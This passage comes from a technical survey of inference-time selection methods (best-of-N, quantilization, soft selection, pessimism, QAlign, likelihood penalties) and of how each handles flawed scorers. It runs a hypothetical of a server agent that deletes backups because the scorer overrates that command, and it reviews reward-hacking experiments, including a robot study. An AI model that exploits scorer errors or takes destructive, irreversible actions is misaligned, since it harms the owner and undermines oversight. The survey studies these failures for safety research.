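If another program has already emptied the server's cache, the only command that still frees 4 gigabytes is the one that deletes the backups. With the same threshold and model, the pass rate drops from 30% to 0.1%, and the agent keeps sampling until it deletes the backups, after about 1,000 draws on average. Refusals create the same problem. If a proposer refuses a request in 99.9% of samples and the scorer passes only compliant answers, threshold selection returns a compliant answer every time, whereas quantilization with q = 0.1 does so at most 1% of the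 time.

The table applies several rules to the original server, where the cache is still full. Giving up counts as a score of zero.

| Rule | Chance of deleting the backups | Average score | Average value to the owner | Average candidates drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 0.1% | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Best-of-6 | 0.6% | 5.6 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Best-of-100 | 9.5% | 23.6 | −14.5 | 100 |
| Random choice from the top 10 of 100 | 1% | 7.0 | 3.0 | 100 |
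| First to free 4 GB | 0.33% | 5.7 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| First to free 50 GB | 100% | 200 | −200 | 1,000 |
| First to free 50 GB, giving up after 10 draws | 1% | 2.0 | −2.0 | 10 |

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives how often this kind of rule succeeds when the scorer makes mistakes. The system draws N candidates and submits a random one from those that a verifier accepts, which gives the same distribution as taking the first accepted one. If a single sample is both correct and accepted with probability a, and accepted at all with probability s, then

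P(submitting a correct answer) = (a/s)·(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

The first factor, a/s, is the precision, or the share of accepted candidates that are correct. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of the N candidates. As N grows, the success rate rises toward a/s, whereas under best-of-N it rises and then falls. But the ceiling of a/s can be low. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the proposer is right 30% of the time, the ceiling is 79%. If it is right 1% of the time, the ceiling is 8%, because nearly everything the verifier accepts is wrong.

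Hard prompts like that are common. A small Llama model attempted a sample of 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. On average, 27% of its attempts were correct, but it almost never solved 44 of the problems. Asking several language models to judge each answer does not reliably help. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on a related set, MATH-500, were accepted by at least six of eight such judges. A majority vote lowers the ceiling whenever it multiplies wrong acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones, which happened on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

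Choosing at random among accepted candidates gives their average precision, while choosing the highest-scoring candidate gives the precision at the very highest scores. Iyengar treats which is greater as an empirical question. Random choice is therefore worse when the scorer is most reliable at the top, and better when the highest scores go mainly to exploits, as on the server.

### Giving up after a fixed number of draws

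Limiting the number of draws fixes the worst fault of threshold selection. If the system stops after M candidates and returns nothing if none passes, the amplification factor cannot exceed M, just as under best-of-M. The exact factor for a passing output is (1 − (1 − q)ᴹ)/q, where q is the pass rate. This never exceeds the smaller of M and 1/q, which is 1/q on easy prompts and M on hard ones.

With M = 16, the agent on the normal server fails to find an acceptable command only 0.3% of the time. On the server with the empty cache, it gives up 98.4% of the time and deletes the backups 1.6% of the time instead of always. But the agent also tends to give up on hard tasks whose correct solution is rare. If one candidate in 200 contains the right repair and nothing else passes, it gives up 92% of the time.

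It also matters what the rule does when it rejects all M candidates. Passing the task to a person keeps the cap at M, and returning one fresh sample from the proposer raises it only to M + 1. Returning the best of the rejected candidates also keeps the cap at M, but the rule then behaves like best-of-M on the prompts where the proposer often fails to produce a good enough candidate.

Huang and colleagues analyze a more general procedure that approximates a chosen target distribution by accepting each candidate with a probability that depends on how strongly the target favors it. The developer sets a ceiling on amplification and a limit on the number of draws. Their bound on the error has two terms. The first covers the parts of the target above the ceiling and shrinks as the ceiling rises. The second covers running out of draws and grows as the ceiling rises, because a smaller share of candidates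 is accepted. So a developer who wants stronger selection has to allow more draws or tolerate more failures.

### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee assumes that the scorer never underrates an output. Safety training can produce behavior that a task scorer underrates, such as asking before a risky step. Suppose the server's owner values the directory listing at 5, because it gives a person a chance to check before the agent removes anything, but the scorer still gives it 0. A single sample is now worth 4.8 to the owner on average, and taking the first command that frees 4 gigabytes is worth 4.3. Selection has made the agent worse by removing its cautious behavior. Quantilization doesn't prevent this, because it limits how much more often bad outputs appear but doesn't guarantee that good ones appear at any minimum rate.

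Carey extended Taylor's theorem to allow some underrating. If the scorer can underrate an output by at most c, the guarantee weakens by a further (1/q − 1)·c. With q = 0.1 that is nine times c, so even modest benefits that the scorer misses can make the guarantee very weak.

Carey shows that if the scorer can underrate outputs without limit but overrate them only by a limited amount, the best guarantee comes from either taking the top-scoring output or copying the base distribution, never from quantilization. If errors have no limit in either direction, only copying the base distribution gives any guarantee. An acceptable average could then include enormous harms offset by enormous benefits, and selection might keep the harms and discard the benefits. MIRI acknowledges this weakness in its announcement, for base distributions in which ordinary actions have very high or very low value, and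 says that quantilizers also do badly in repeated games.

Carey tested quantilization on three control tasks, each with a misleading score. In Mountain Car, the task was to drive a car out of a valley, but the score rewarded being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot had to travel forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the score was the game's own, but the true objective also penalized a trick that traps the ball between two bumpers. People supplied 901, 3,835 and 380 recorded attempts at the three tasks, respectively. To build each quantilizer, Carey trained a network to imitate only the best-scoring fraction of the recordings, ranging from one half down to one hundredth. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the recordings and a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the score.

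The quantilizers beat the maximizing agents on true performance in all three tasks. The maximizing agents parked on the right-hand hill in Mountain Car, leaned forward and fell over in Hopper, and used the trick in pinball. In Hopper, the quantilizer trained on the top 1% did substantially better than plain imitation, but those trained on larger fractions did not. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

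These results don't follow the theory closely. Quantilization did best in Hopper, which had no guarantee. Only Video Pinball met the conditions for the guarantee, because the trick there could only lower true performance relative to the score. Carey points out that the networks saw only samples from the base distribution and only approximated the quantilizer, so the cap of 1/q may not have held. A system that samples from a language model and returns a candidate unchanged does not have that problem. The experiments support quantilization as an alternative to maximizing a bad score, but they give little reason to prefer it to the unselected behavior, and they did not involve language models.

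### Tests of "good enough" with language models

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies satisficing to text. Its method, SITAlign, maximizes one score, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above set levels. A first experiment tested whether a threshold was a sensible target for harmlessness. Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, wrote 20 responses to each prompt in a safety dataset. A reward model rated each response's harmlessness from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged whether the response was harmless. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the responses that scored at least −12 to be harmless.

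That result is some evidence that a threshold can replace maximization, but up to a tenth of the passing responses could still be harmful. The experiment measured responses before any selection for helpfulness. If the harmful responses that pass tend to be rated more helpful because they answer dangerous questions, picking the most helpful passing response would favor them.

SITAlign works one token at a time. It takes the proposer's ten most likely next tokens, generates continuations to estimate how each would affect every score, and adjusts the token probabilities to favor the main score. It adds weight to any score at risk of missing its level. The levels apply to an average over possible next tokens, so a finished answer may still miss them.

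The main comparison was with multi-objective decoding, which maximized a weighted combination of the scores. The experimenters set SITAlign's threshold so that its answers won or tied against the baseline model's on harmlessness half the time. SITAlign then improved the win-tie rate for helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4, by 22.3% over multi-objective decoding, but did worse on harmlessness. With humor as the second score, the gain in helpfulness was about 10%. Raising the harmlessness threshold reduced helpfulness, and beyond some point it barely improved harmlessness.

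These results suggest that stopping at "harmless enough" sacrifices less helpfulness. They don't show that it protects against a flawed scorer, because SITAlign still maximizes its main score, which can be wrong. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether satisficing reduces overoptimization.

A threshold also needs a score that shows whether an answer is acceptable. Most reward models learn from comparisons between pairs of answers, which show only which answer is better. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* changes the data by letting labelers reject all the answers they compare. The model learns the log-odds that a labeler would choose an answer over rejecting them all, so a score of zero separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. How good an answer must be to score above zero depends on the prompt.

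The experiment used a 270-million-parameter model that continued film reviews, with a sentiment classifier in place of human labelers. Under best-of-N, the number of unacceptable reviews that the reward model approved rose from 104 with one candidate to 210 with 32, even though the average true score also rose. The proposed alternative draws candidates in batches, stops once the best one so far passes a threshold, and can return nothing if none does.

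The threshold rises with the number of candidates. The researchers collected scores on hard prompts and found the fraction F of single candidates that scored below zero. For N candidates, they set the threshold so that all N would fall below it with probability F. If a single candidate has a 2% chance of passing on a hard prompt, the chance that at least one of 32 passes is also 2%. With a fixed threshold, it would be 48%.

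With two batches of 16, wrong approvals fell from 210 to 63, fewer than with a single candidate, while the average true score dropped only from 0.486 to 0.466. The comparison changed the threshold and the batching together, so the stricter threshold may account for much of the difference. A second setting kept the threshold at zero and stopped at the first acceptable batch. It was 22% faster on average than best-of-N but lacked the protection of the stricter threshold. Because the model was so small and the labels were simulated, the experiment shows that the training method can work but gives little indication of how it would handle dangerous outputs.

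Thresholds also need checking when the proposer changes. On three sets of programming problems, Iyengar confirmed an earlier finding that verifiers accept a larger share of wrong answers from stronger models. For verifiers that give scores, the cause was where the threshold was set, so a threshold that worked with a weaker proposer may be too lenient for a stronger one.

### Does more selection always mean more danger?

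Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, argues that quantilizing a language model gains little. A developer would start with a model that imitates people and ask it to describe how a good person would do the task. A single sample is about as safe as that person and no more capable. Keeping the best of many samples can exceed that person's capability, but only by selecting outputs that are less likely under the distribution the developer trusts. Those outputs include the plans of a brilliant biologist, but also those of a deceptive AI imitating one. On this view, a quantilizer becomes more dangerous to the same degree that it becomes more powerful than the model.

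Jermyn adds that gaining this power takes many samples. Selecting the top fraction q takes about 1/q samples and yields only log(1/q) of selection. A thousand samples give about 10 bits, where each bit halves the set of outputs, and every further bit doubles the number of samples needed. Jermyn doubts that this could compete with training a larger model for longer.

The complaint that this takes many draws is right, but it applies to best-of-N as well. Best-of-1,000 takes 1,000 draws and produces a KL divergence of 5.9 nats, while accepting the first candidate in the top thousandth takes 1,000 draws on average and produces 6.9 nats.

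Jermyn's claim that power and danger rise together holds mainly when the task needs something the proposer seldom writes. For rare outputs that the scorer ranks highly, the factor 1/q, like a cap on N, applies equally to brilliant solutions and disastrous ones. But much of the benefit of search comes from outputs that are already fairly common. At q = 0.3, the server agent more than triples its value to the owner, while the chance of deleting the backups rises from 0.1% to 0.33%.

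One commenter replied that quantilizers were never meant to be safer than the model they sample from. The commenter said they should be compared with a system that maximizes a score, in cases where the base distribution is safe and the task needs only mild filtering. Carey's experiments fit this reply, since quantilization clearly beat maximization but only sometimes beat imitation. The same commenter thought a greater danger was that the training distribution might not be safe. Another noted that the guarantee needs a limit on hidden cost, and Jermyn answered that useful limits probably don't exist.

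Prompting makes it harder to say what the trusted distribution is. *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) describes a prompted language model as already a quantilizer over human text, with q equal to the probability that a person would have written the prompt. For an unusual prompt, q is tiny, so the guarantee relative to ordinary human writing is very weak. Safety testing of the model's answers can provide a more useful starting point, but only for the kinds of prompt tested.

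Commenters also suggested avoiding this drawback by training a student model on the selected outputs, or by repeatedly feeding a model its own outputs so that its typical output gradually improves. Jermyn was not much reassured by the gradual version, because a smooth path could still lead from an average person to a dangerous model. The cap on amplification supports this worry because it limits each round separately, not the total. A student that exactly matches a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make an output up to 10 times as likely as the original model did. If the developer then quantilizes the student in the same way and trains another on the result, the factor can reach 100, and after a third round 1,000.

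## Does weighting candidates by score work better than always taking the top one?

Quantilization and threshold selection ignore how far a candidate's score exceeds the cutoff. Soft selection uses that information: it still chooses at random, but gives higher-scoring candidates better odds. In experiments, it has beaten best-of-N mainly when the scorer was unreliable. It is hard to decide how closely the odds should follow the score, because the best setting depends on how often and where the scorer is wrong.

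### How soft best-of-N works

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced the standard version. The system draws N candidates, scores them r₁ to r_N, and picks candidate i with probability

P(i) = exp(rᵢ/T) / [exp(r₁/T) + … + exp(r_N/T)].

This formula is called the softmax, and T is the temperature. Suppose four candidates score 1, 2, 3 and 4. At T = 1 their weights are 2.7, 7.4, 20.1 and 54.6, which add up to 84.8, so the top candidate is chosen 64% of the time. At T = 4 the weights are 1.3, 1.6, 2.1 and 2.7, and the top candidate is chosen 35% of the time.

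| Score | Chance at T = 4 | Chance at T = 1 | Chance under best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 3% | 0% |
| 2 | 21% | 9% | 0% |
| 3 | 27% | 24% | 0% |
| 4 | 35% | 64% | 100% |

The rule becomes best-of-N as T approaches zero. As T grows very large, every candidate has the same chance of being chosen, which is equivalent to sampling the proposer once.

If all four scores are correct, average quality is 2.5 for a uniformly random choice, 2.8 at T = 4, 3.5 at T = 1 and 4 under best-of-4. If the top candidate is worthless and the other scores are correct, the order reverses, and the averages are 1.5, 1.4, 0.9 and 0 respectively.

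The exact output probabilities in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* imply two limits on how much selection can raise an output's probability. Selection can multiply it by at most N, the number of candidates, as under best-of-N. It can also multiply it by at most exp(R/T), where R is the gap between the highest and lowest possible scores and T is the temperature of the selection rule. With scores from 0 to 1 and T = 0.5, no output becomes more than 7.4 times as likely, however many candidates the system draws.

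The second limit is useful only if the scores have a sensible scale. For the server agent, clearing the cache scores 5 and deleting the backups scores 200. Like best-of-16, soft best-of-16 at T = 2 deletes the backups practically every time that command appears among the candidates. It also sometimes picks a useless listing over clearing the cache. Raising T to 100 lowers the limit to 7.4, but the rule then hardly distinguishes a listing from clearing the cache.

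Replacing each score with its percentile removes this problem. An output's new score is then the share of the proposer's outputs that score no higher, which is 0.7 for the listing, 0.999 for clearing the cache and 1 for the deletion. With T = 0.05 and many candidates, the agent clears the cache 99% of the time and deletes the backups 0.34% of the time. The average value to the owner is 4.3, about the same as for the quantilizer with q = 0.3. Soft selection can therefore match quantilization here, but only by discarding how large the scorer's largest error is.

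### The distribution that soft selection approximates

If the temperature T stays fixed while the number of candidates N grows, soft best-of-N approaches a fixed distribution. Each output's probability in that distribution is proportional to its probability under the proposer times exp(r/T), where r is the output's score. No other distribution with the same KL divergence from the proposer has a higher average score.

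*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the KL divergence between this target and the rule's output shrinks in proportion to 1/N. For scores between 0 and 1, the divergence is at most sinh²(1/(2T))/N nats. At T = 0.5, 16 candidates bring it below 0.1 nats. At T = 0.1, the same guarantee takes about 55,000 candidates, because the target then depends heavily on outputs that a small sample would miss.

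These results concern the score, not true quality. A distribution with the highest average score for its KL divergence may still get that score from the scorer's mistakes.

Khalaf and colleagues propose a related rule, Best-of-Poisson, with only one setting, μ. The system draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, generates that many candidates and takes the top scorer. For percentile scores, the rule's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the average score it achieves. Its largest amplification factor is μ + 1, the average number of candidates, so it protects against rare outputs as well as best-of-N does with the same average number of candidates.

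### Does true quality peak only once?

Khalaf and colleagues prove that average true quality changes direction at most once as selection becomes stronger. It can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The third pattern is reward hacking, and they call the fourth "reward grokking".

The theorem is stated for any bounded measure of true quality, but its limit of one turn does not hold for all of them. Suppose outputs are worth 1 if they score between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. Under best-of-N, average quality is 0.40 at N = 1, 0.60 at N = 4, 0.07 at N = 30 and 0.95 at N = 3,000, so it turns twice, rising, falling and then rising again. The error in the proof is that it treats a function that changes with N as fixed. The conclusion still holds if true quality itself turns at most once as the score percentile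 rises. That condition fails when a scorer overrates a fairly common trick but rates rare excellent answers higher still.

Even in its narrower form, the result covers best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson but not soft best-of-N with a fixed number of candidates. Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge this gap in an appendix.

### Finding the peak with HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune method looks for the turning point using a calibration set of outputs that have both a score and a true rating. It converts the scores to percentiles, then searches for the setting at which slightly stronger selection stops raising average true quality.

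The best temperature for soft best-of-N depends on the covariance between score percentile and true quality among the candidates, weighted by their chances of selection. If the covariance is positive, higher-scoring candidates are still better on average, so a lower temperature helps. HedgeTune looks for the temperature at which the covariance averages zero.

Because most searches lack true ratings, Khalaf and colleagues suggest collecting ratings once, from a stronger reward model or a language model judge that would be too expensive to run on every query. Mistakes in those ratings carry over into the chosen setting. Calibration also provides little information about rare disasters, because an output with a base probability of one in a million has only a 6% chance of appearing in a set of 60,000.

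In their first experiment, Pythia, a small open language model, wrote 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. The researchers treated a reward model's scores as the truth and built a faulty scorer that agreed with them except at the top, where it reversed the order. Even when only the top 5% was wrong, soft best-of-N at the best temperature did about 10% better than best-of-N from roughly N = 50 onward, measured by the chance that the chosen summary beat a random one by at least 10% in true score. The researchers used the true scores to pick the temperature, so the result shows what soft selection can gain with good calibration, and a developer without true ratings shouldn't expect the same gain.

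A second experiment trained scorers with 44 million parameters and treated a larger reward model's ratings as true quality. The scorers learned from 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with 25% random label noise, and rated 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. With a tuned temperature, soft best-of-N reached the peak in true quality and avoided the later decline. Tuning N in ordinary best-of-N also avoided the decline, so much of the benefit came from limiting how strongly the scores affected selection. When a scorer consistently disagreed with the larger model, it was best not to select by score.

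*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* also finds, in theory and in experiments, that soft selection reduces overoptimization, especially with a poor scorer.

### Inference-time pessimism

Huang and colleagues replaced the exponential weights with linear ones. In their method, InferenceTimePessimism, an output with score r has weight

w = max(0, (r − λ)/β).

The developer sets β, and a larger β keeps the result closer to the proposer. The system draws N candidates and calculates the cutoff λ that makes their average weight 1. It then goes through a set of N candidates and accepts each with probability w/M, where w is the candidate's weight and M is the weight of the highest possible score. It returns the first candidate it accepts, or a fresh sample if it accepts none.

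Suppose four candidates score 1, 2, 3 and 4, the maximum possible score is 4, and β = 1. The cutoff is then 1.67, and the weights are 0, 0.33, 1.33 and 2.33. The system never accepts the candidate scoring 1, and it accepts the others 14%, 57% and 100% of the time when it reaches them.

Linear weights limit amplification much more tightly than exponential ones. If scores run from 0 to R, linear weights make no output in the target distribution more than 1 + R/β times as likely. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that limit is 11, compared with about 22,000 for exponential weights at a temperature of 0.1.

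Drawing more candidates makes the system follow its target more closely but does not move the target. The regret bound therefore contains no term that grows with N, unlike the bound for best-of-N. Once N is large enough, and leaving out constants, it is

regret ≲ √(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β,

where C again describes coverage and ε² is the scorer's average squared error. Setting β to ε/√C makes all three terms equal to √(C·ε²), and Huang and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this in the worst case by more than a constant factor. Quality can still fall as N grows if it starts out better than the bound, but it cannot fall below the level that the bound guarantees.

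The developer still has to choose β without knowing C or ε. For a prompt with C = 5 and ε = 0.01, the best β is about 0.0045. If the scorer is less reliable on the next prompt and ε is 0.08, the same β makes the last term about 1.4. Quality is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, so the bound then guarantees nothing. The method removes the danger of drawing too many candidates, but a developer can still trust the scorer too much.

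Extreme errors also remain a problem with weighting. In the server example, with raw scores, no value of β leaves the owner better off than taking a single sample would. Even at β = 10, the agent deletes the backups 2% of the time, because a candidate's weight still rises with its score.

In experiments, Huang and colleagues compared best-of-8,192 with InferenceTimePessimism at the best β they found. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to single samples for the language model Mistral-7B with four scorers. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MATH contains harder ones.

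| Scorer size (parameters) | GSM8K, best-of-8,192 | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-8,192 | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | −12.1 | +4.2 | −20.1 | +10.3 |
| 2 billion | +22.5 | +25.4 | +47.5 | +46.2 |
| 3 billion | +58.3 | +57.3 | +133.1 | +129.6 |
| 7 billion | +63.7 | +53.2 | +102.1 | +91.4 |

Pessimism turned a loss into a gain with the weakest scorer but reduced the gain with the strongest. The comparison somewhat favors pessimism, because the researchers tuned β but fixed N at a large value. They report that best-of-N performs about as well when N is well chosen. They attribute this to the tasks marking answers only as right or wrong, a case in which their theory predicts that best-of-N is nearly optimal. They expect pessimism to have a larger advantage when quality is graded more finely, such as when a grader checks the whole proof and not only its final answer.

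### Is pessimism too cautious?

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, object that rules like InferenceTimePessimism make poor use of an informative scorer. With a cutoff of zero, linear weighting gives an answer scoring 0.9 three times the weight of one scoring 0.3. Exponential weighting at a temperature of 0.1 gives it about 400 times the weight. If excellent answers are rare and the scorer gives them higher scores than the rest, linear weighting will still usually select a lesser answer.

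Hsu and colleagues tie the better choice to the distribution of scores on each prompt. In their analysis, stronger selection is worth the risk when high scores are rare, but they recommend more pessimistic selection when many outputs score near the top of the scale. Their method estimates the shape of the upper tail from the candidates' scores and uses that estimate to move between exponential and linear weights. They report better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences, across a range of proposers and scorers.

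Estimating the tail of the score distribution lets the degree of caution vary by prompt, but the estimate relies on the same scores that may be wrong. A rare exploit with a very high score can look like a rare excellent answer, so the adjustment is better suited to improving average quality than to preventing rare disasters. *From Curiosity to Caution* also argues against planning for the worst possible scorer, and instead proposes a "caution" penalty on unfamiliar responses.

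### Sampling from the target instead of searching

Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, use a different procedure, QAlign, to sample from the exponentially weighted target. It starts with one complete answer from the proposer. At each step it picks a random position in the current answer, keeps the text before it and has the proposer rewrite the rest. It accepts the new version with probability

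min(1, exp((r_new − r_old)/T) · L_old/L_new),

where L is the length of each answer. A better-scoring answer of the same length always replaces the old one. At T = 1, an answer that scores one point lower replaces it 37% of the time. Over many steps, the chain visits answers in the proportions that the target specifies. On tasks with definite answers, QAlign returns the most common one in the chain. For open-ended tasks, it returns the text most similar to the others.

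Faria and Smith contrast this fixed target with best-of-N. Under strong assumptions, best-of-N resembles sampling at a temperature that falls as N grows, from about 0.73 standard deviations of the score at N = 10 to 0.32 at N = 1,000. With more computation, best-of-N therefore relies more heavily on the scorer, while QAlign relies on it to the same degree and approximates its target better.

QAlign, which weights candidates by score, averaged 67.1% across five benchmarks covering mathematics, knowledge, truthfulness and following instructions. Best-of-N, which takes the top-scoring candidate, averaged 53.5%. Both used an 8-billion-parameter model and 1,024 samples per question. Part of the gap probably comes from voting, since a plain majority vote among ordinary samples, without any scorer, averaged 62.3%. QAlign also beat a majority vote from a version of the model trained on human preferences,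 which averaged 65.6%, although the trained model was slightly ahead on three of the five benchmarks.

On GSM8K, with a scorer trained for the task, best-of-N did better than QAlign for a while, but its error rate later rose while QAlign's kept falling. On altered versions of the problems, where the scorer was less reliable, QAlign needed a large budget to match plain voting.

Faria and Smith set QAlign's temperature, T, without true ratings by choosing a value at which the chain accepted about half of its proposals. This keeps the chain moving, but it does not show that the resulting target distribution is safe.

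The limit of N times p requires independent samples, so it also doesn't apply to QAlign, which builds new answers on text accepted in earlier steps. A rare output can therefore become more likely as the chain moves toward it. Voting offers some protection because a harmful answer must be common in the chain to win. The experiments measured accuracy and did not test whether QAlign preserves refusals or other trained dispositions.

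### A robot with a faulty scorer

The most direct safety test of these ideas comes from robotics. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering* (November 2026), Khattar, Liu and colleagues measured what happens when a robot searches using a scorer with known errors. π0.5, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements, proposed the candidates. It performed each of 60 simulated tasks ten times, including tasks such as placing objects without hitting obstacles or touching a human hand.

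At each decision, the model proposed N short action sequences, with N between 1 and 75. The scorer simulated each sequence for five control steps and gave equal weight to safety and progress on the task. The robot carried out the best-scoring sequence and then planned again, for up to 200 control steps.

The researchers introduced three errors into the scorer's simulation while leaving the robot's actual environment unchanged. The first added random noise to the predicted positions of objects, with a standard deviation of 10 centimeters in each direction. The second made the simulated arm respond too weakly to commands, and the third made it respond too strongly. The researchers also tested an accurate scorer for comparison.

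With the accurate scorer, going from one candidate to 75 raised the share of attempts that finished the task safely from 43.8% to 49.8% and cut the share with any safety violation from 10.3% to 4.5%. With the faulty scorers, safe completion rose to only 47.0% on average and violations fell to only 9.1%, so the scorers' errors removed most of the reduction in violations.

Performance on some tasks got much worse as N increased. With the overresponsive simulation, safe completion on the hardest human-safety tasks fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. A larger set of repetitions showed a similar decline. When the task was to hand over a soda can, noise in the predicted positions cut safe completion from 50% at N = 5 to 10% at N = 75. When the task was to place a banana, the underresponsive simulation raised violations from 40% at N = 5 to 80% at N = 50.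 The soda can and banana results rest on ten attempts per setting, and Khattar and colleagues selected these examples after seeing the results, so they show that performance can decline this much but not how often it does.

### What soft selection and recalibration changed

Khattar and colleagues then kept N at 75 and tried soft selection at four levels of sharpness. At higher levels, selection follows the scores more closely. The table shows the best of the four for each error.

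| Scorer error | Safe completion, best-of-75 | Safe completion, soft | Violations, best-of-75 | Violations, soft | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position noise | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% | 2 |
| Arm underresponds | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 16 |
| Arm overresponds | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% | 8 |

The gains are modest, and no single level was best on both measures for every error. A sharpness of 0.5 lost most of the benefit. Each safe-completion figure has a margin of error of roughly 3 percentage points, and picking the best of four settings after seeing the results makes the gains look somewhat larger than they are.

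Two of the soft results also exceed the 49.8% that the accurate scorer reached with best-of-75, so soft selection may help for reasons besides the errors the researchers introduced. One possible reason is that even the accurate scorer evaluates only the next five control steps, so the candidate it scores highest is not always best for the whole task.

Recalibration changes how much safety and task progress count toward the total score. The researchers used saved decisions to choose the weights that gave the best average result in the accurate simulation. On the hardest human-safety tasks with the overresponsive arm, soft selection at N = 75 completed 43 of 50 attempts safely with the new weights, compared with 34 with the original weights.

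The improvement did not carry over to all tasks. On 57 tasks not used to fit them, the new weights helped slightly with the overresponsive arm, but with the underresponsive arm they cut safe completion from 54.2% to 48.8% and raised violations from 3.2% to 5.1%. With position noise, they raised safe completion by about 2 percentage points but also raised violations slightly, even though the researchers had fitted and tested the weights on the same tasks.

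In the position-noise case, the fitted weight on safety was zero because the noise made the predicted safety violations so unreliable that ignoring them gave a better average score. A serious risk of calibrating for average reward is that it can remove a safety signal because the signal is noisy.

### Why filtering for predicted safety did not help

The robot can choose an unsafe action either because task progress raises the action's score more than the predicted violation lowers it, or because the scorer misses the violation. A filter that rejects every action with a predicted violation prevents only the first kind of mistake.

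To isolate the second kind, Khattar and colleagues took saved decisions from 40 of the tasks under position noise, used a filter to keep only apparently safe candidates, and chose the one with the most task progress. As the number of candidates rose from 5 to 75, the number of unsafe choices the filter missed rose from 95 to 161. A larger set gave the filter more chances to pass an unsafe action that also scored well on progress.

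Part of this increase may come from hard decisions at which the smaller search would have stopped. With five candidates, the filter rejected every option at 268 decisions, and the count leaves those out. With 75 candidates, it always found something to accept. This is still a danger for a deployed system, because a larger search can replace a safe stop with an action that only appears safe. The researchers did not test whether stopping would have been safe.

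Missed violations also increased with N under the other two errors, from 17 to 50 with the underresponsive arm and from 16 to 42 with the overresponsive one. These counts come from the original weighted score without a filter. A filter would not have changed those choices, because each chosen action already had the most task progress among the candidates that looked safe.

### How far the robot results apply to text models

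The mechanism behind the missed violations does not depend on robots, so it should also apply to a language model with an imperfect safety filter. The result is a measured example of the problem that *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* constructs in theory.

The sizes of the effects are much less transferable. The scorers were physics simulations with errors that the researchers added, while a text reward model has errors learned in training, such as a preference for long or flattering answers. Those errors may affect many candidates in the same way, and soft selection offers little protection when most of the high-scoring candidates share a flaw.

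The robot also chose again every five control steps, up to 40 times per attempt, so the experiment is closer to a language-model agent issuing commands than to a chatbot choosing one reply. Even without search, 10.3% of attempts included a violation, so the experiment provides little evidence about behavior that safety training has reduced to one in a million. For behavior that rare, the limit on amplification is more informative than the robot's average results, and soft selection improves on best-of-N only when its temperature and score scale make that limit smaller than N.

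## Can a penalty on unlikely candidates keep search within trained behavior?

Unlike soft selection, which uses only a candidate's score, a likelihood penalty also uses the proposer's probability for the candidate, and lowers the ranking of candidates the proposer would rarely produce. This has worked well in board games. In language models, the simplest version has mostly failed to beat best-of-N, partly because a text's probability is a poor indicator of the behavior it contains.

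### Adding the proposer's log-probability to the score

The most direct penalty returns the candidate y with the highest value of

r(y) + β · ln p(y),

where r is the score, p is the base probability and β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is negative and falls by 2.3 each time the probability drops tenfold. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, derive the formula from KL divergence. A rule that always returned y would have a divergence of −ln p(y) from the proposer, so the formula subtracts β times that divergence from the score. At β = 0 the rule is best-of-N, and at very large β it returns the most probable candidate.

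With raw scores, no value of β makes the server agent behave well. Clearing the cache (score 5, base probability 29.9%) outranks listing directories only if β is below 5.9, and outranks deleting the backups only if β is above 34. At any β below about 30, the agent deletes the backups whenever that command is among the candidates, because the logarithmic penalty grows too slowly to offset a score of 200. Above that, the agent lists directories, which is useless.

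Percentile scores solve this problem, as they do for soft selection. The listing then scores 0.7, clearing the cache 0.999 and the deletion 1, and any β between about 0.0002 and 0.35 ranks clearing the cache first. At β = 0.1 the deletion ranks last, so the agent deletes the backups only if every candidate is that command. But a correct repair with the same base probability of 0.1% and the same top score would also rank last.

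Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason such a penalty might help in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*. They study a version that chooses at random instead of always taking the top candidate, and show that it maximizes the average score under the worst error from a limited set. Within that set, the scorer can overrate an output of base probability p by at most β·ln(1/p), so the set includes the deletion's 400-point error only if β is at least 58. At that β, with raw scores, the distribution that best balances score against KL divergence clears the cache only 31% of the time, about as often as a single sample, and still deletes the backups 3% of the time.

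### How length and wording distort likelihood

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so each extra token lowers it. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a 20-token answer has a log-probability of −14 and a 200-token answer −139. With β = 0.1, the longer answer needs a score 12.5 points higher to win, even though its tokens are just as likely as the shorter answer's.

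The penalty also depends on how a candidate is worded. Jinnai and colleagues point out that KL divergence treats "Yes I will do it." and "Yes I'll do it." as completely different outputs. When the proposer can express the same behavior in many ways, each wording gets only a small part of the behavior's total probability.

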